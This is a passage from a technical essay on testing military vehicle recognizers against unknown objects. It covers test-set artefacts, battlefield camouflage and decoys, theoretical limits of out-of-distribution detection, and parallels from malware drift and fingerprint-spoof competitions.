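The size of the error is easy to estimate. Let *c* be the share of "unknown" images that contain a known object, *R* the rejection rate on real unknowns and *F* the false rejection rate. If the recognizer treats the mislabelled images like any other images of known objects, then

measured rejection rate = (1 − *c*) · *R* + *c* · *F*

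With *c* at 10%, *R* at 80% and *F* at 5%, the measured rejection rate is 72.5%. Even a recognizer that rejected every real unknown would score only 90.5%. AUROC also falls. The mislabelled images contribute 0.5 on average, so the highest possible value is 1 − *c*/2.

The UNICORN contests had a version of this problem. In 2023, 1,553 of the 3,745 test unknowns (41%) were sedans or SUVs towing trailers. Sedans and SUVs without trailers were known classes, as were pickups with trailers, so the trailer itself was not new. If the recognizers had scored the unknown sedans and SUVs like the known ones, no team's AUROC could have exceeded 0.79. The best AUROC was 0.85, so at least one recognizer used information from the trailer or the surroundings.

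By the same arithmetic, an AUROC of 0.995 allows known vehicles in at most 1% of the "other" images, which makes the perfect scores of 2024 look stranger. People labelled the UNICORN classes by hand, and a leftover class of 2,000 small images would have to be remarkably clean to meet that limit. A few mislabelled vans would not affect a score based on an artefact.

Fixing contamination can create artefacts, because a tester who replaces doubtful images with clean ones from another source also changes the collection. *ImageNet-OOD* raises this concern about NINCO and a similar set, OpenImage-O. Its own unknowns come from the larger archive that supplied the known classes. On OpenImage-O, three newer detectors beat the simplest baseline by 0.033, 0.043 and 0.055 in AUROC. On *ImageNet-OOD*, the differences were 0.007, zero and −0.003. The two sets also contain different classes, so the collection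 may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who chose a detector by its lead on OpenImage-O might have gained nothing.

### How to check a test set

Most of these checks are cheap, and a tester can run the first three on an existing archive.

1. **Try to find the unknowns without opening the images.** Compute an AUROC from file position alone, then from file size, date, viewing angle and crop dimensions. A value far from 0.5 in either direction reveals an artefact. Shuffle the files, give them random names, save them all in one format and strip the collection records before anyone runs a recognizer. Then repeat the check.

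2. **Mask the target and retest.** Black out a square of the same size in every image, so that the mask doesn't reveal the size of the vehicle, and make it large enough to cover the radar shadow. Retrain the recognizer on masked library images and run it on masked known and unknown test images. If AUROC stays well above 0.5, the surroundings are helping to identify the unknowns. Shaya adjusts the contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise a bright vehicle would darken the background even after the mask had hidden it. Where vehicles are off-centre, Shaya also trains a network on the position of the mask alone. On ATRNet-STAR this gave an accuracy of 5.2%, so placement revealed a little about the class, but far less than the background did.

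3. **Run an untrained network.** A network with random weights has learned no classes, so its familiarity scores should give an AUROC of about 0.5. When *ImageNet-OOD*'s developers tried this, several detectors scored blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy images as more familiar. On their own unknowns, AUROC stayed near 0.5. On radar images, a large, bright vehicle might also move the result away from 0.5, so a tester should run this check on the masked images too.

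4. **Match site, sensor and crop.** Collect known and unknown vehicles at the same place on the same day, alternating between them and swapping their parking spots. Use the same angles, resolution and processing, and cut all the images with the same program. With an existing archive, keep only the angles and settings that both groups share.

5. **Test known vehicles from the unknowns' collection.** If the launcher is available only at a second site, take a library vehicle there and record it under the same conditions. As with rendered library vehicles, if the recognizer rejects many of these images too, much of its rejection rate on the launcher may be due to the site. This is the most useful check when the tester cannot match the collections.

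6. **Look at the unknowns.** Have two people check every unknown image for library vehicles, including vehicles parked at the edge of the crop. At ten seconds an image, 2,000 images take each of them less than six hours. Small radar images are hard to judge by eye, so they should also have the matching optical images or the collection log. They should not know which images the recognizer accepted. Testers who inspect only the recognizer's apparent mistakes, and delete those that turn out to be known vehicles, will raise the rejection rate every time they find one. They will never find the known vehicles that the recognizer wrongly rejected, which the test has counted as successes.

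## How the novelty an adversary fields differs from the novelty a tester picks

A test set can pass every check for collection artefacts and still contain unknown vehicles unlike those an opponent would field. Testers pick unknowns before the recognizer enters service, from the vehicles they can get images of, and usually give each one similar weight. An opponent's crews change their vehicles to survive or to deceive, often after the developer has finished training the recognizer, and an army may field one new design in large numbers.

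Public evidence for these differences comes mainly from the war in Ukraine and one American experiment. Photographs and footage show well enough what people did to their vehicles, but claims about the effect on recognition software rest almost entirely on expert opinion.

### Museum bombers and bombers under tyres

Developers and testers both depend on the vehicles they have access to. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* reports, citing the outlet Clash Report, that Ukrainian forces trained targeting software on Tu-95MS, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers in a museum at Poltava. If the claim is true, the choice was sensible, because the museum has the right types of aircraft and anyone can photograph them from every side. A tester with the same pictures could withhold the Tu-22M3 from training and use it as the unknown.

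Bombers at Russian bases had changed in a way this test would not cover. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up the infrared image that a cruise missile compares with its stored pictures, but said the effect was unknown. Others thought they might give some physical protection against drones.

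A later article, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, presents the first explanation as confirmed by the US military, based on a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of a change that makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She named no model and gave no error rate in the quoted remarks, so they are an informed opinion about software in general and weaker evidence of what the Russian crews intended.

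Combat also hasn't settled whether software can recognize an aircraft with tyres on its wings. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases, and Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports damaged and destroyed aircraft at four of them. Footage described in The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) shows tyres on the wings of a targeted aircraft. But hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft* reports that the drones combined autonomous algorithms with manual control. A person watching the video could recognize a bomber under tyres, so a hit doesn't show that the software recognized it.

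### The same Marines with a different motive

An experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows how much motive can matter. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described it to Paul Scharre, whose book *Four Battlegrounds* is the source for Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, they were told to try to touch it without being detected.

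Root says the system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to approach it. Two somersaulted for about 300 metres, two more hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

The same Marines supplied both the training data and the novel behavior. Holding back one Marine's images from training would have tested whether the system could detect an unfamiliar person walking, but not whether it could detect someone somersaulting, because the Marines had no reason to somersault until they were trying to win a contest.

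The story is still weak evidence about software. It comes from one official's recollection, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) retells the same book, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither account gives the number of Marines the system would have detected that day if they had walked normally. Eight misses in eight independent attempts would be consistent with a true detection rate as high as 31%, and these attempts were not all independent, because several of the Marines worked in pairs. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

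The system was also a detector, not a recognizer, and a recognizer's rejection rate does not include people or vehicles that a detector misses.

Many wartime changes have the simpler motive of protection. The "turtle tank" is usually a T-72 covered, mainly against drones, with what Army Recognition's *Everything We Know About Russian Turtle Tanks in Ukraine* calls "super cage armor". One took hits from about 25 mines and drones before another drone disabled it, according to Trench Art's *One Very Tough Russian Tank Got Hit 25 Times* (2025). Trench Art's *The Monstrosity* describes a version with metal quills that set off drones before they reach the hull.

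These articles report how the armour affects explosives, but none reports a measured effect on recognition software. A shell over the turret and hull could plausibly hide much of what a recognizer has learned about a T-72, whether or not the crew had thought about recognizers. Testers would then have to decide whether to label the tank a T-72 or an unknown, as they do for any near variant. Crews also have good reason to copy designs that help them survive. Withholding the T-62 in the MSTAR archive doesn't reproduce this selection for survival, because the T-62 wasn't included for having survived attacks.

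### New paint after the training date

Photographs that appeared in 2026 show Russian military trucks painted with zebra stripes. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* also quotes Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, who thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realize. Neither expert reports a test of the stripes on a drone's software.

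Humphreys adds that any one pattern would work only briefly, because the developer would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The army could then change the paint. A truck with black-and-white swirls had appeared by the time of the article. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, said that Russian forces kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting, but declined to give specifics.

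Moore had made the same point about the tyres. If retraining takes six months, she said, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day.

A recognizer's performance against a changing opponent depends on how fast the opponent changes and how fast the recognizer can be retrained. If the opponent changes its paint pattern every six months and retraining takes two months, the recognizer has not been trained on the current pattern for a third of the time. If retraining also takes six months, the recognizer is never trained on the current pattern. Testing just after retraining would measure only the recognizer's best period.

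An adversary may field a new design after a recognizer has been trained, but test sets rarely reproduce this order. The MSTAR images date from the 1990s, and random splits ignore when each design appeared. A tester could instead train on older designs and use later ones as unknowns. This would imitate the delay between training and the arrival of a new design, though even the newest design in the archive would be older than whatever an adversary fields next.

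### One design in large numbers

Tests usually give each unknown class similar weight, or weight it by the number of available images. In the field, how often each class appears depends on how many the adversary produces. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, alongside its armed drones. The decoys carry a lens that strengthens their radar echo so that they resemble armed Shaheds. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine.

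A test with equal numbers of images of ten unknown types would give each type a tenth of the weight. In a swarm like those, two designs could account for most of the decoys and nearly half of everything in the air. A recognizer could reject the other eight types perfectly and still fail on the two most common ones. The swarms consist of aircraft seen by air-defence radars rather than ground vehicles, but an army could concentrate on one ground decoy in the same way.

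Maurin says the decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A decoy can therefore pay for itself if the defender fires an interceptor at it, whether a person or a program mistook it for a real target. He calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers his proposal and "not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to make a stronger claim.

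There is even less evidence that decoys on the ground work. In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along supply roads. According to the article, the mannequins are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, but there is no reliable data on whether they work. The Russian military has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw weapons away from the real ones.

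### Why a good result may not carry over

There is no general guarantee that a detector that rejects withheld vehicles will also reject these newer objects. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for any familiarity score of a very broad kind, there are some unknowns on which it does no better than guessing.

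Suppose a recognizer produces only three scores and rejects every image with the low one. The numbers here are invented:

| Images | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library vehicles | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| Bulldozer, used in the test | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| New launcher | 5% | 35% | 60% |

The recognizer rejects the bulldozer 90% of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.95. It rejects the launcher 5% of the time, the same as its false rejection rate, with an AUROC of 0.5. The bulldozer's results would be the same however the recognizer performed on the launcher.

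A launcher can have the same scores as library vehicles without looking like them, because a score reduces an image to one number. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two abstract variables, which could stand for a vehicle's length and height. Suppose the two vary independently around an average among library vehicles, and the score depends only on the distance from that average. In a second group, the longer vehicles are always the taller ones. Both groups can have the same distances, so the score can't separate them. A score that measured how length and height vary together would detect the second group, but it would miss others.

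The proof assumes that the detector scores one image at a time and can give different images the same score. It also assumes that the detector has the exact frequency of each library image, so more training data would not help. Most importantly, it puts no limit on what the unknowns may be, so it proves that troublesome unknowns exist among all possible images but not that an army could build one.

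In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether a method trained only on library images can approach the best possible result as it gets more of them, whatever unknowns turn up later. It cannot if any mixture of known and unknown images is allowed. They developed this answer further in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

The "compatibility" condition requires a single classifier to come close to the best result on both library vehicles and unknowns, for every unknown under consideration. When the library is fixed, training can succeed only if this condition holds. Each result is achievable separately, since a classifier that rejects everything makes no mistakes on unknowns and one that rejects nothing can be perfect on library vehicles. But if a decoy and a real T-72 can produce the same image, no single classifier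 can come close to both.

Detecting unknown vehicles can be unlearnable even when known and unknown vehicles never produce the same image. Fang and colleagues prove this for families of classifiers with limited complexity (finite VC dimension), provided that for any given image some classifier in the family rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many images a classifier in the family can accept. Neural networks of a fixed design generally have limited complexity in this sense.

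The impossibility result has an exception when the number of possible images is finite, as it is for digital images. But in the simplest case, with one known class, the exception requires the family of classifiers to include almost every possible way of dividing the images into known and unknown. There are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 55 by 55 pixels with 256 grey levels, so the exception has little practical use.

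Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both content and style. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove guarantees for their own detector and analyse how its performance depends on the properties of the data. Such guarantees are useful if the tester can argue that the vehicles in use will meet their conditions. Handwritten digits would meet Fang and colleagues' condition for a tank recognizer, but a good decoy would not, because it is meant to match a real tank in both content and style.

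Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures with photographs to errors in the model of the known images, not to overlap between known and unknown images. Nobody would expect a house number in a collection of animals and vehicles, however large. If known and unknown images never overlap, a perfect model of the known ones would separate them perfectly.

Those errors can be tiny. In one of their examples, a million known images are equally likely and 10,000 unknown images should have zero probability, but the model gives the unknowns 1% of the total probability. Each unknown image then has a probability of one in a million, slightly higher than the 0.99 in a million for each known image, so every unknown looks more familiar than every known one.

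Better models could help distinguish a turtle tank from an ordinary T-72, because their images should differ. If a decoy gives the sensor the same image as the real vehicle, telling them apart would require another sensor or several looks over time rather than a better model.

Results from one set of unknowns sometimes carry over to another. The rankings of Mukhoti and colleagues' networks did, but Inkawhich's good results on simulated vehicles did not carry over to withheld ones. A tester who wants to apply a result to a new set of unknowns needs evidence that the two sets are alike in the ways that affect the recognizer.

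### What limits an opponent

Real armies choose from far fewer possibilities than the theorems allow, usually without seeing the recognizer. An opponent is unlikely to know the recognizer's library, threshold or training images. Watching the battlefield gives only rough clues, since a painted truck may survive because of its paint, the weather or a distracted drone pilot. As Maurin notes, not every targeting chain is automated, so the opponent may be trying to fool a recognizer that isn't being used.

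This is a good argument against assuming the worst possible unknown in every test. It is weaker for changes that affect software by accident, such as armour that a crew adds against drones, which may also affect recognition with no extra effort. The Marines' tricks don't seem to have required knowledge of the algorithm either, since Root mentions only that they had a week in front of the sensor and an incentive to get past it.

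Changes also have drawbacks. Turtle armour adds weight and hinders the turret. The Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks* describes the tank as slow and unwieldy, with poor visibility for the crew, and expected the design to be an evolutionary dead end. Yet in October 2025 Trench Art was still describing one that had kept advancing through some 25 hits. The War Zone's *New Russian Turtle Tank With Cage-Like Armor Emerges On Ukrainian Battlefield* explains the trade-off, in which the tank absorbs attacks long enough for other vehicles to get through.

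Rebuilding every tank costs much more than adding paint or tyres, so a limit based on cost rules out the rebuilding but allows many surface changes. That limit still helps the tester, because the theorems leave the unknowns unrestricted, whereas an army can field only what its workshops can produce. A test plan could state that it covers changes to paint, nets and attached objects but not new hull shapes. Someone who knows the opponent's vehicles could then challenge the list.

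### When rejection helps the opponent

Some changes should make a vehicle easier to reject as unknown. A tank under a metal shed may not resemble anything in the library, and Humphreys expects dazzle paint to make trucks look unlike a classifier's training images. A recognizer could reject such vehicles more often than the tester's withheld classes, in which case the test score would be too pessimistic.

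An opponent may want a high rejection rate. It paints a supply truck to keep it from being attacked, and the paint has worked if the recognizer rejects the truck and nobody looks at the image. A decoy is meant to draw an attack, so it succeeds when the recognizer identifies it as a target.

| What the opponent fields | Useful answer for the opponent | What the tester should count |
|---|---|---|
| Library vehicle made to look unfamiliar | No detection, or a rejection that nobody checks | Missed and rejected vehicles |
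| Decoy made to look like a library vehicle | The library vehicle's name | Decoys given a name |
| New hostile vehicle | A harmless name, or a rejection that nobody checks | Each outcome separately |

One rejection rate for all three would add the opponent's successes to its failures.

How a rejected image is handled matters as much as the rejection. Humphreys says a person can easily see through dazzle paint, and Brave1's spokesperson says a human always authorizes Ukrainian drone strikes. If every rejected image goes to an analyst with time to study it, the paint does little more than delay the painted truck's identification. Maurin points out that even a failed decoy may use up an analyst's attention, so enough decoys could leave the painted trucks unchecked.

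### Novelty that nobody chose

An adversary may field unfamiliar vehicles because of a shortage, rather than to protect its forces or deceive a recognizer. *Running on empty* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025) cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that heavy losses forced Russia to send obsolete tanks to the front. Older tanks may even be easier for testers to obtain than new ones, and MSTAR already includes the T-62.

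Russian infantry also attack in golf carts, motorcycles and compact cars, according to Trench Art. A compact car full of soldiers may look the same from above as one carrying a family, and a vehicle-type label cannot show who is inside. Allied vehicles can be unfamiliar too, such as when a partner country brings a troop carrier that the developer never photographed.

Civilian traffic is probably the largest source of novelty that nobody chose. Ukrainian drones have attacked trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share. De Cubber warns that a recognizer trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military, which is a reason to keep its classes narrow. But narrow classes would also make it easier for a repainted military bus to go unrecognized.

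Testers have a better chance of sampling civilian traffic fairly, because its drivers are not trying to exploit the recognizer's mistakes. A count of vehicles on the roads where the recognizer will operate would show which types to collect and how much weight to give each. Testers would need to repeat the count when the front moves or people evacuate. Unfamiliar civilian vehicles may greatly outnumber military ones. If 1,000 of them use a road each day, a recognizer that rejects 95% as unknown will still label 50 as military.

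## Estimating how far the choice of unknowns inflates the score

A tester's mix of unknowns rarely matches the mix the recognizer will meet in use. The resulting error in the rejection rate, called inflation, depends on how often the recognizer rejects each kind of unknown and how common each kind is in the test and in the field. Testers can measure how often each kind is rejected, but they have to guess the field mix. Writing down the guess lets others challenge it.

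### Two averages of the same rates

Divide the unknowns into kinds, such as near variants and withheld classes. Write *R*ₖ for the rejection rate on kind *k*, *t*ₖ for that kind's share of the test unknowns and *f*ₖ for its share of the unknowns in use. The test reports the average of the rates weighted by *t*ₖ, while the user gets the average weighted by *f*ₖ. The difference is

inflation = Σ (*t*ₖ − *f*ₖ) · *R*ₖ

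where Σ means adding up over all kinds. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of unknown | Rejection rate | Share of test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different objects | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Withheld classes, or vehicles like them | 85% | 50% | 30% |
| Near variants | 60% | 0% | 70% |

The score in the test is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 85%, or 92%. In use, it is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 85%, or 67.5%, so the inflation is 24.5 percentage points. The recognizer gives a library name to 8% of the unknowns in the test and 32.5% in use, about four times the share.

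A reader who disagrees with the assumed field mix can use the three rates to recalculate the result for another mix, which the 92% alone doesn't allow. If near variants made up 30% of the unknowns in use and withheld-like vehicles the rest, the rate would be 77.5% and the inflation 14.5 points. If very different objects made up 80% and withheld-like vehicles the rest, the rate would be 96.2%, and the 92% would be slightly too low. Even without assuming a mix, the reader knows the rate lies between 60% and 99%, because it is a weighted average of the three rates.

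The formula assumes that each kind has the same rejection rate in the test and in use. That may be optimistic if, for example, the tester's near variants carry one extra fuel drum and those met in use carry a metal shed. If the recognizer rejected only 50% of near variants in use, the overall rate would fall by another 7 points, to 60.5%. Reweighting can't correct this second error, so the tester would need better examples of the kind.

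### When the opponent picks the design

Suppose an opponent has ten decoy designs, and the recognizer's rejection rates for them average 90%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the opponent builds equal numbers of each, the recognizer will reject 90% of the decoys. But a decoy works when the recognizer labels it as a known target, so the opponent would prefer to build only the design with the lowest rejection rate.

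If the ten rates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 12.3 points, below the mean of 90%, which is roughly 78%. It would be about 83% with three designs to choose from and about 70% with a hundred.

The normal distribution fits badly here, because it puts about a tenth of the designs above 100%. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%, can have the same mean and standard deviation but a longer tail of low rates. It gives an expected lowest rate of about 75%.

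Both figures assume that the opponent can find the lowest rate, which is hard without access to the recognizer. The opponent might instead pick the design that looks best on indirect evidence, such as which decoys drew fire. In the normal case, the expected drop is then 12.3 points multiplied by the correlation between that evidence and the true rates. A correlation of 0.5 gives a rejection rate of about 84%. With no correlation, the rejection rate stays at 90%, however many designs the opponent has.

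The tester also has to separate real differences between designs from chance. With only 20 images of each design, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 7 points around a rate of 90%. If the observed standard deviation were 8 points, chance would account for most of the variance. The real standard deviation would be a little over 4 points, and the expected lowest rate about 83%.

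### Three classes are not 600 images

Images of one vehicle resemble each other. If the recognizer rejects one picture of a launcher, it will probably reject the next, so the second picture adds little information. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much the outcomes agree within a class. It is 0 if images of the same class agree no more often than images of different classes, and 1 if every image in a class has the same outcome. For *K* classes with *m* images each, the equivalent number of independent images is

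*n* = *K* · *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

With three classes, 200 images of each and a within-class correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 600 / 60.7, or about ten. If the measured rejection rate is 75%, treating the 600 images as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. Using ten instead widens it to about 27 points either way, and even that interval is too narrow, because three classes are too few to estimate how much classes vary.

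More images of the same vehicles barely help. As *m* grows, *n* approaches *K*/*ρ*, which is ten in this example. Cutting the number of images per class from 200 to 20 only lowers *n* from ten to nine. Ten classes with 20 images each would use a third as many images as the original set but be equivalent to about 30 independent images instead of ten.

The 0.3 is an assumption. With an average rejection rate of 75%, it implies a standard deviation of about 24 points across classes. Testers could estimate the real figure from each class's rejection rate, but military papers seldom publish those rates.

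Higdon reported in 2001 that military evaluators usually built confidence intervals from a binomial distribution, which treats every image as an independent trial. He recommended logistic regression instead, because it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 and can include several test conditions at once, but the plain form he used also assumes that images are independent. A simple alternative is to resample whole classes. This means drawing classes at random with replacement, taking all the images of each class drawn, recomputing the rejection rate, and repeating the process a few thousand times. With three classes, the interval will still be too narrow, but extra pictures of one bulldozer will no longer shrink it.

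Testers can also give each class a pass or a fail, for example by failing any class that the recognizer rejects less than half the time. If a share *q* of all the unknown classes in use would fail, the chance that five tested classes all pass is (1 − *q*)⁵, which falls to 5% when *q* is 45%. So after five passes out of five, the upper limit on *q* at 95% confidence is still 45%. Ten passes out of ten lower the limit to 26%, and a limit below 10% requires 29 out of 29.

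Those limits apply only if the tester drew the classes at random from all the classes the recognizer will encounter, which testers seldom do. For five vehicles chosen for convenience, the true limit could be higher or lower than 45%, and there is no formula for it.

### Malware in date order

Computer security researchers have measured something close to this inflation, since they can sort malicious programs by date. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and harmless if none did, and left out the rest. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, such as the permissions an app requests.

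In one test, they mixed apps from all five years at random, trained on nine-tenths of them and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. In another, they trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years. Their main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of malicious apps caught) and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), so it is low if either is low.

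| Measure | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| F1, trained on 2014 and tested on later years | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Average monthly F1, first year after training | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second year | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third year | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth year | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Average monthly recall, all four years | 39% | 40% |

The 0.36 for DeepDrebin is probably too low. The error counts that Kan and colleagues give elsewhere imply an F1 of about 0.45, and the monthly scores average 0.49.

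Recall is the closest of these measures to a rejection rate, because both measure the share of objects that should be flagged that are flagged. Kan and colleagues don't give recall for the random split, but an F1 of 0.85 requires a recall of at least 0.85 / (2 − 0.85), or 74%, even with perfect precision. Drebin's recall therefore fell by at least 35 percentage points when the split was chronological. The same calculation for DeepDrebin gives a drop of at least 32 points.

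Kan and colleagues attribute the gap to how malware develops. Programs come in families of close relatives, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data. In actual use, however, new families appear after training.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, reported a similar result on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58 for Drebin and from 0.83 to 0.32 for MaMaDroid, which models how the functions in an app call each other.

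They also took harmless and malicious apps from different periods, which is like photographing the launcher in another season. F1 was then 0.77 for Drebin and 0.65 for MaMaDroid, well above the date-ordered results, perhaps because the classifiers were partly sorting apps by date. On the larger data set, a similar mismatch lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30, so a collection artefact can also make a classifier look worse than it is.

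The malware figures don't transfer directly to vehicles. A random split lets the classifier train on relatives of nearly everything in the test, whereas a withheld-class test excludes the unknown vehicle from training. Part of the 35 points is the normal drop in score when a classifier is tested on a new family, and a withheld-class score already includes that drop. The comparison fits better where the tester's "new" variants closely resemble vehicles in the training set.

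Software is also much easier to change than a tank, and the errors differ. A malware classifier fails by calling a new malicious app harmless, whereas a military recognizer fails by mistaking a new vehicle for a known one.

The size of the gap also depends on the field. Kan and colleagues found much less decay with malicious Windows programs, where the monthly F1 averaged 0.80 over 21 months. For PDF files it averaged 0.97, though over only ten weeks. If the gap varies this much between kinds of malware, subtracting 35 points from a vehicle recognizer's score would not give a reliable estimate.

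Inflation does seem likely to grow with the age of a military recognizer, as it did with Drebin. Drebin's F1 was 0.75 in the first three months after training, not far below its score on the random split, and 0.14 in the last three. A vehicle recognizer should also get worse as new designs accumulate, although probably more slowly. Users of a test report therefore need the date of the training data as well as the rejection rate.

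Retraining removed most of the decay. When Kan and colleagues retrained every month on all the apps that had appeared so far, the monthly F1 averaged 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, but this required correct labels for 201,490 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions, 1,993 apps, raised the averages from about 0.5 to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin. An army would need to obtain images of each new vehicle and identify it, so even a few labels may take a long time to obtain.

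Kan and colleagues also gave the classifiers a reject option, which quarantined doubtful apps for a person to check. It raised the monthly average from 0.50 to 0.54 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.61 for DeepDrebin, but it left 29,391 apps to check for Drebin and 35,127 for DeepDrebin, about 15% and 17% of all the apps tested.

### Fingerprints made from new materials

Fingerprint spoofs are a closer parallel to decoys. A spoof is an artificial finger made to look like a real one, and the scanner's software should reject it even if it is made of a material the developer has never seen. The LivDet competition has tested such software since 2009. Until 2023, its organizers gave competitors images of real fingers and spoofs for training, then tested the software on new images.

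Early editions of the LivDet fingerprint competition used much the same spoof materials for training and testing. In 2015, the organizers added some unseen materials to the test, and from 2017 every test material was new. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three best entries missed an average of 4.97% of the spoofs in 2017 and 4.75% in 2019. These rates might suggest that the software could handle new materials.

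In 2021 the figure was 27.02%. The organizers had added a new way of making spoofs, called ScreenSpoof. They photographed fingerprints left on a phone screen, printed the processed picture on a transparent sheet and used the print as a mould. In earlier spoofs made by the usual method, the person pressed a finger into the mould.

ScreenSpoof explains only part of the increase, because the three best entries still missed an average of 17.13% of the spoofs made in the usual way. Micheletto and colleagues suggest that the lack of glue-like material in the 2021 training set was another cause. A blend called Mix 1 was in the tests in both 2019 and 2021 but was much harder to detect in 2021. It was unseen both times, so its difficulty seems to have depended on what else was in the training data. Similarly, an unfamiliar recovery vehicle might be easy for a recognizer trained to reject a similar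 vehicle and hard for one trained to reject only lorries.

Different teams entered each year, which makes comparisons between editions rough. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021), in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition*, provide a better one, because they ran the same software on both kinds of spoof. The materials and the threshold were the same, and the share of real fingers rejected barely changed. These are the shares of spoofs missed by four of the ten entries in one of the challenges, with the average for all ten:

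| Entry | GreenBit scanner, usual method | GreenBit, ScreenSpoof | Dermalog scanner, usual method | Dermalog, ScreenSpoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLWLivDetW | 8.2% | 54.4% | 2.8% | 40.2% |
| ALD_C | 31.8% | 83.3% | 4.7% | 60.1% |
| LivDet21CanC1 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 59.1% |
| LivDet21DanC1 | 25.4% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of all ten | 26.6% | 54.3% | 7.2% | 54.1% |

All the spoofs came from materials that were absent from the training set the organizers supplied. A tester who used only the usual method would have reported that the average entry caught 93% of the spoofs on the Dermalog scanner. Against an attacker who used ScreenSpoof, the average entry caught about 46%, so the usual method inflated the score by 47 points. The inflation may have been larger, because the 40.2% for JLWLivDetW doesn't fit the overall accuracy that Casula and colleagues report for that entry. If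 that accuracy is right, the entry missed nearly all the ScreenSpoof images on that scanner.

LivDet21DanC1 did much better on ScreenSpoof with one scanner and much worse with the other. Its developer had trained it on extra data, which may be why it differs from most of the others, but the paper doesn't establish this. Spoofs made by new methods aren't always harder to detect, either. In 2013, the spoofs that the organizers made by dusting fingerprints with magnetic powder were a much weaker threat than spoofs made by the usual method.

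Two later editions also had high error rates. In *LivDet2023*, Micheletto, Casula and colleagues (2023) report that entries missed an average of 14.91% of spoofs on two scanners the organizers had named in advance and 39.58% on two they had not. However, three things changed together: the scanners were undeclared, competitors had no training spoofs from them, and all the test spoofs for them came from ScreenSpoof.

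The organizers supplied no training data for 2025, so that developers couldn't tune their software to the competition. In *LivDet2025*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) report that the three entries for ordinary scanners missed 16.4%, 27.3% and 96.2% of the spoofs. The entry that missed 16.4% wasn't usable as a complete system, because it failed to match 99.7% of real fingers to their owners. Orrù and colleagues call detecting unknown attacks an open problem.

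LivDet is a better guide to decoys than the malware results, because a spoof, like a decoy, succeeds by being mistaken for the real thing. Training on known spoofs also resembles training a recognizer on in-library confusers. But the competition's organizers made every spoof, including the ScreenSpoof ones, so the results compare one tester's choice with another's and don't show what criminals use. An attacker can also buy a fingerprint scanner and practise on it, which is rarely possible with an enemy's recognizer.

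### One weak material

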